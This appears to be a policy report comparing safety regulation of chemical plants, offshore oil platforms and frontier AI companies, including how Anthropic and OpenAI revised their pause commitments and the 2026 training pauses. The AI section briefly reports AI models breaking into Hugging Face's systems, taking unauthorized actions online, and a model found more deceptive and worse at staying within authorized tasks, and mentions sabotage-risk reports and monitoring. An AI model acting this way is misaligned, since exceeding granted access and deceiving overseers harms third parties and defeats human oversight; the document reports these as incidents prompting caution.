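American chemical plants also have to follow two sets of federal rules on preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers. It requires companies to analyse what could go wrong in each dangerous process, maintain the equipment and investigate near misses. The EPA's Risk Management Program protects people outside the plant. It is based on the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 and requires plants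 that use extremely hazardous substances to send the agency a new plan every five years, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | Federal process-safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | The trade association, while each company sets its own targets | OSHA and the EPA, under acts of Congress |
| **Who checks** | The company itself | The company's own audits and government inspectors |
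| **What a breach costs** | Pressure from other chief executives, and expulsion in theory | Fines, and sometimes prosecution |
| **Who can stop the work** | Nobody | A court, if an agency shows that the danger is urgent |

Neither agency licenses chemical plants as the NRC licenses reactors, so a plant can run for years before an inspector comes. BP's Texas City refinery was subject to both sets of rules when it exploded in 2005. The campaign group Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at plants in the EPA's programme, in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. That is a poor record for plants under legal supervision, though it doesn't show how many accidents there would have been without the rules.

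The EPA's rules have also changed with each president. The agency tightened them in January 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in March 2024, when it required plants to get outside audits after an accident. On 24 February 2026 it proposed loosening them again. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would cut back or remove requirements on outside audits, safer technology, employee participation and public information, among others. The agency expects companies to save roughly $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget. In August the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year. In late September the change was still a proposal.

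The EPA partly justifies the cuts by saying it has no specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidents. The studies of Responsible Care somewhat support its doubts about audits, although certifying a management system is different from auditing a plant that has just had an accident. But there has been little chance to collect data on the requirements. Many of the 2017 requirements never took effect (Sidley, *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update*, 2026), and companies had until 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 ones.

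## Offshore oil: safety cases and regulators with conflicting duties

Unlike an American chemical plant, an oil platform in British waters can't start up until a regulator accepts its operator's written argument that the platform is safe. Britain adopted this rule after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. The United States considered a similar rule after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, but it mostly chose other reforms, one of which it reversed in 2026.

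### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump, apparently without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. Many men died waiting in the living quarters. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, said in Parliament in November 1990 that fewer might have died if someone had told the men to get out any way they could (Hansard, 1990).

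Occidental's permit system was supposed to show each shift which equipment was out of use. It had failed before an accident that killed a worker in 1987. The government prosecuted Occidental and a court fined the company, but the system was still faulty in 1988.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, but had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, said there were only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

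These inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which oversaw production as well as safety. Some people saw this as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Cullen recommended moving safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated dangerous factories on land, and the government agreed. But Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. He was defending his own department, though most members of a committee that considered the question in 1980 had preferred to leave safety there. Britain probably moved the job more because it wanted a single regulator with experience of major hazards than because anyone had proved a conflict.

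HSE's new offshore division opened in April 1991 with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, its chief executive reported (Barrell 1992, in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*).

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's older offshore rules mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures. Cullen wanted most rules to set goals instead, and he wanted operators to show how they would meet them.

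Under the regulations that took effect in 1993, the operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and estimate how likely and how deadly each one is. It must show that its precautions reduce the risk to the lowest "reasonably practicable" level. The safety case must also explain how managers control safety from day to day, how auditors outside the line of management will check them, and how workers will shelter and escape. The operator consults the workers' safety committee and sends the case to HSE, whose specialists assess it and decide whether to accept it. Operating without an accepted case has been illegal since the end of November 1995, and the operator must keep the case up to date.

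Barrell explained that a company can refuse a precaution as not reasonably practicable only if the cost is so disproportionate to the risk that paying it would be unreasonable. The company has to prove this. Suppose a fire wall would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills 20 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, on a platform with 25 years left to run. On average it would save

20 × (0.001 − 0.0002) × 25 = 0.4 lives

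If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the wall's benefit is £0.8 million. If it costs £1 million, the company should still build it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If it costs £10 million, 12.5 times the benefit, the company could probably refuse.

But the operator supplies the estimates. If its engineers had estimated both chances of a fire at a tenth of these values, the calculated benefit would be £80,000, and the company could make the same argument against the £1 million wall. Boeing obtained a lenient standard for its flight-control software in a similar way, by proposing a hazard rating that was too low.

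The rule assigns the burden of proof better than NASA did before both shuttle accidents, when engineers had to show that something was unsafe. Under the rule, an operator has to show that its platform is safe, so missing evidence is a reason not to run it.

### Whether British platforms became safer

The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". HSE based this finding on risk figures from a limited number of safety cases. Such figures would fall if operators made their platforms safer, but also if they got better at writing reassuring safety cases.

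Researchers at Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve said Cullen's report had been the main influence. Before the regulations existed, companies had also made engineering changes such as fitting emergency valves to pipelines. HSE estimated that complying would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

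No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people, but such disasters were already rare. There was one in the 21 years from the start of British offshore gas production in 1967 until 1988. At that rate, the chance of none in the 31 years since safety cases became compulsory everywhere would be e^(−31/21), or about 23%.

The United States had a higher reported rate of deaths per hour worked in offshore drilling than Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia (Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*). It also had the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that American companies were failing to report many injuries. The death rates favour the British system over the American one, but they can't show that the safety case made the difference. Norway also had a lower death rate than the United States, without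 requiring British-style safety cases, and most offshore deaths come from smaller accidents than the ones safety cases are mainly meant to prevent.

### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

Many managers in the Aberdeen survey supported safety cases but found the process too bureaucratic. Companies often hired contractors to do the risk calculations because they lacked the expertise, so their own staff may have learned less from the work.

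A military accident showed how badly a safety case can go wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case meant to find such dangers. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open while giving the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.

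This objection is serious because an author who starts from the conclusion that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Defenders of safety cases rightly reply that independent challenge is part of the method, and that a case nobody has tried to refute is unfinished. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which approved the work without examining it properly. The ministry also owned the aircraft and wanted to keep it flying. HSE does not own the platforms or compete for the operators' business, and it can stop them from operating.

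Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on risk, and involve the people who operate the aircraft. He also wanted an independent regulator for military aviation, which Britain set up in 2010.

### Deepwater Horizon and the Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, approved drilling plans and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana, and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico.

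President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. It blamed the spill on mistakes by BP, by Transocean, which owned the rig, and by Halliburton, which supplied the cement that should have sealed the well. A pressure test showed that the seal had failed, but workers decided that the well had passed. The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk even though safer alternatives existed. Seven of those decisions saved time.

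No regulation specified how to run the pressure test or what counted as a pass. The commission found that demand for revenue and pressure from the industry had often led MMS to favour development over safety. The agency's budget had shrunk or stayed flat for twenty years while deepwater production boomed. Industry opposition had also helped defeat a proposal to collect more data on accidents, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses.

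The industry was already influencing MMS in 1991. The agency was planning to require safety management systems, but the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, asked for time to write a voluntary standard, and MMS agreed. The standard API published in 1993 did not cover drilling rigs, according to a passage quoted in Oil Change International's *API is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*. The government did not make safety management systems compulsory until September 2010.

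| | United States before 2010 | Britain under the safety case rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | MMS, often by adopting the industry's technical standards | Government sets the goals, and the operator proposes how to meet them |
| **Who checks** | MMS, which also leased the seabed and collected revenue | The operator's auditors and HSE |
| **What a breach costs** | Mostly modest fines | Prosecution, or losing permission to operate |
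| **Who can stop the work** | MMS | HSE, which can also refuse to let it start |

The industry thought the commission had generalized too much from one accident. API's Erik Milito accused it of "casting doubt on an entire industry" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). Randall Luthi, a former MMS director, pointed out that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident (Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel*).

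Luthi's figures show that disasters were rare, but they are less reassuring than they seem. Macondo eventually cost BP more than $60 billion, so one such disaster in 14,000 deepwater wells averages more than $4 million per well. There had also been warnings in the Gulf, where companies reported 79 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which they lost control of a well.

### The institute the commission wanted

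The commission recommended British-style safety cases for the riskiest wells. It also wanted the industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body. The institute would audit companies, which might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. If it worked well, the government could make membership compulsory.

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from API. Its co-chairmen, Graham and Reilly, told Congress that API was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", because it works by consensus and had a record of lobbying against stricter safety rules. Requiring consensus makes it hard to set a standard that the worst members would fail.

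API went ahead anyway with the deepwater safety programme it was already developing when the commission reported, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The campaign group Oil Change International protested in *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role*. API opened the Center for Offshore Safety in Houston in 2011. The center has its own board but is part of API.

The center shares lessons among its members and publishes their combined safety figures, but it does not give them INPO-style ratings that affect their insurance. In 2013 the Interior Department required operators to have accredited outsiders audit their safety management systems. It later approved the center, which is part of the industry's lobbying group, to accredit those auditors. The audits are an improvement on the voluntary standard of 1993, but the regulator does not have to accept a company's safety management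 system before the company drills, whereas HSE would have to accept its safety case first.

### The split and the merger

After the spill, the Interior Department divided MMS into three. One office collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs. The commission wanted Congress to make the separation permanent and give the head of safety a fixed term of five or six years. Congress did not, so the separation depended on orders from the interior secretary.

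On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum recombined the leasing and safety bureaus through an order titled *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The new agency resembles MMS, except that revenue collection remains separate. The order says the merger will reduce duplication and improve safety, and that it will also help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. It argues that the main cause of Deepwater Horizon was operators' failures, not the way MMS was organized. Operators' failures were the immediate causes, but the commission had also found that the government's rules did not address several of these and that its regulators lacked the expertise to deal with others.

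Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, thinks a merged agency can still prioritize safety if its leaders want to. But he said that having a separate bureau automatically put a safety official in regular meetings with the department's leaders. Before that, safety had come up in those meetings mostly after accidents (Northey and Stevenson, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026). The commission's lead investigator called the merger "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

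The Interior Department has promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the transition (Interior Department, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*). In August, however, it proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic and said this was in line with the merger order. The same month, the merged agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). A job move does not prove that an official favoured the industry, but the prospect of one gives officials a reason not to antagonize future employers.

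Staffing may matter more than how the bureaus are organized. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in early 2026. The Trump administration wanted to cut this to 874 while leasing more of the seabed and starting offshore mining. Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and would save on support staff. But in late 2025, the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska had written in a public comment that staffing at his office was already "below sustainable levels." Northey and Stevenson found that the administration put him on leave after the press reported the comment.

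## AI company safety policies: what happened to promises to pause

An oil company in British waters has to convince a regulator that its platform is safe before it starts production. AI companies have mostly set their own conditions for going ahead, and judge for themselves whether they have met them. They publish these conditions in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards a model's capabilities require. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and its main rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some of their work anyway.

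### How a framework works

The company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company then tests whether its new models have reached the threshold. If one has, the company must have certain safeguards in place. These may include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content) and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops training. Without this last step, a company could carry on even after missing its own safety deadline.

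Testing has proved harder than Anthropic expected. In a post on its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards when in doubt, though a company in more of a hurry could use the same results to justify not applying them.

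### The promise to pause and its early revisions

Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. They point out that Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

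Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Version 1.0 of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the American government to regulate the danger. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

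Anthropic loosened other terms too. In October 2024 it admitted finishing its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company brought ASL-3 into force later that month. The timing recalls Silicon Valley Bank, which changed its risk model after breaching its limits, but Anthropic published its change and gave a reason. It thought the biological danger was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That is plausible,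 but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree before it changed the standard.

Anthropic raised a third threshold in early 2026. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It raised the threshold two weeks later.

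### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. But protection against theft by hackers working for powerful states, which the old policy had required for more capable models, became a recommendation to the industry.

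Anthropic added four things to make up for the lost promise.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The company describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will "strive to avoid" weakening them "simply because we are unable to achieve them."

**Risk Reports** assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing one "every 3-6 months". In each report, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit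 Trust, whose trustees appoint directors.

Anthropic says it "will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". It must get a review only when a report "covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted". Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that definition, and said in February that none yet did.

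An appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of Anthropic's promise to pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain the risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that their models are safe, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

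Anthropic therefore promises to wait when it is well ahead, or when everyone else is already careful. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by waiting. As in the two-company example, such a conditional promise works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

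Later revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.1, in April, stated that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances, and the policy now reads "we would strongly consider pausing". Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, reduced the number of employees who must see the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic made this change to protect sensitive information, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

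Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for the second time since February. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the main reason that progress has doubled in speed. AI that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't count. The company says, plausibly, that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but a limit is weak if the company can redefine it as its models approach it. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

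### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was changing the policy in anticipation.

Anthropic also had other reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a danger had arrived, and the American government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". A company that had promised to wait for such security might have to wait indefinitely,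 even without competitors.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause. Fines can cause the same kind of information avoidance. This is a good reason to worry about the old policy, but letting somebody else decide when a model has crossed a threshold could also fix the problem.

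The argument about competition depends on how much a careful company influences the others. Suppose its models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's carry a 3% chance. The combined risk is

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 4%

If the careful company stops, the 1% risk it creates disappears. Stopping therefore makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the rival's risk from 3% to above 4%, perhaps because the rival has less safety research to borrow or nobody to embarrass it. The numbers are made up, but any version of the argument holds only if the company's good influence reduces risk by more than the company adds, both directly and by making its rivals hurry.

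Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the influence is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that a company can have some of this influence without leading.

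The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses these concessions to argue, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that this is a bad bargain if even the most responsible company's standards are far too low. Amodei's account of recruitment is reasonable evidence that companies copy one another's popular practices. It is weaker evidence that they would copy practices that slow them down for months, and Anthropic's own retreat from the pause suggests that these are harder to spread.

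### GovAI's assessment and other criticism

Williams and Freund, whose views are their own and not GovAI's, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, since they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other company regularly explained why it had decided to go ahead, and because a model can be dangerous even when only staff are using it.

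They still had serious worries. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then releasing the model. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have prompted governments to solve the problem of competition. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and some might now weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic would also be "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

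Being honest about a promise is better than pretending, but this doesn't settle how much Anthropic should have promised instead. Williams and Freund suggest modest additions that wouldn't have required the company to fall behind, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability.

They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for controls on AI, told Axios the race might not have escalated if companies had tried to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic replies in its post that its framework helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, which now require developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic meets those requirements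 through separate documents, so the Responsible Scaling Policy itself remains voluntary.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promised not to release a model whose risk was still high after safeguards, and not to continue developing one whose risk was still critical.

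In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the ratings to two. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026) explained that a model is Critical in computer security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

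The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could give all of them grounds to loosen their requirements.

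| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the standard** | The chief executive and the policy's officer propose it, and the board approves it | OpenAI |
| **Who checks** | Mostly staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | A committee of staff, with outside testers for some models |
| **What a breach costs** | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation |
| **Who can stop the work** | The chief executive and the policy's officer, or the board | Senior managers, or the board |

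### A score for every framework

In December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in established high-hazard industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or named the capability at which it would stop development.

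These scores rate policies as written. A company could write an excellent policy and ignore it, as Occidental did with its permit system on Piper Alpha, or write a vague one and behave carefully. The researchers also assumed that practices from older industries suit AI, although nobody has decades of AI accident data from which to calculate a risk limit. Still, the low marks for pausing show that few companies had committed to stopping at any definite point, even before Anthropic withdrew its promise.

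### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's security tests. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, might reach the Critical level for computer security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, says these two developments underscored the growing risks.

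For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and error, on the models it planned to release next. It was still holding back its largest planned run, though smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It also expanded its monitoring of models in training. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI estimated the expanded monitoring took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used.

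OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Liu put its second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, with an operating loss of $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue at more than $11.5 billion. On the simplest view of competition, OpenAI should not have slowed down. But Liu also noted that some observers suspected the pause was a marketing exercise, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders had no way to check. The Hugging Face break-in is enough to explain a pause, though it also means that OpenAI acted after an accident and not only because of a threshold.

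Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning about two weeks later, after its models also took unauthorized actions on the internet. It had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety measures were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. This is the clearest case of a company accepting a commercial cost, because OpenAI gave up a release it had already scheduled. The cost was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,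 in November.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. It had also restricted its employees' use of one model. Reports differ on the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing the latest model, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, says the company pushed back the training of its next one by at least six weeks. Both say Anthropic might wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier.

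Amodei called such delays costly. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, nevertheless rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise suggests they didn't expect a short pause to do much damage.

### Whether competition explains the changes

The companies mostly kept the promises that didn't demand too much of them. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into force and has kept them, at what it calls reasonable cost. It has also met some of the roadmap's goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, almost three months early, although the company itself judged the result. OpenAI's framework called for strict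 controls on a Critical model during development. The company suspended work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements, even though it wasn't yet sure that the model had reached that level.

The promises that changed were mainly about expensive safeguards for future models. This is what one would expect if competition were eroding the promises, and Anthropic says competition was its main reason. But competition doesn't fully explain the changes. Anthropic changed its testing schedule and several thresholds because the tests were slow or the definitions unclear, and it dropped its promise to pause before any rival had forced it to make that choice.

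The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can act cautiously despite competition. But the pauses were short, and most followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies. None tested Anthropic's original promise to stop until its safeguards were ready, even while others went ahead. Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he favours training pauses that apply to every leading developer and has suggested that Congress let a federal agency decide when one is needed.

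## AI companies' joint pledges to governments from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy because it had written the policy alone. The leading AI companies have also made three sets of joint promises to governments, at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. A joint promise should be easier to keep, since a company that runs an expensive test expects its rivals to run it too. This works only if each company can find out whether the others are keeping their word, and the three pledges did little to make that possible.

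### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The companies made eight promises. Before releasing a model, they would have their own staff and outsiders attack it to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to research AI's risks to society and to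 build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, though these last two promises would be hard to break.

Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models on the market at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had at first promised rather little. The promises had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking them, much as in the early years of Responsible Care.

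The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October 2023, President Biden addressed some of these issues with an executive order that required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. That March, Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from a page on its website. After the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal, Anthropic said it still stood by them.

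### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea, which were hosting an AI summit in Seoul, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. They included most of the big American developers as well as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

These promises were more specific. Each company would publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and describe how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and only had to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

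Because the pledge had a deadline, anyone could check whether a company had published something. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, SaferAI's researchers had frameworks from twelve companies to score, though twenty had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only four days, so the pledge can have prompted at most nine of the twelve. Several of those nine appeared in the last weeks before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect.

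The pledge had less effect on what the documents contained. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI said it would revise the draft within three months, but took about six.

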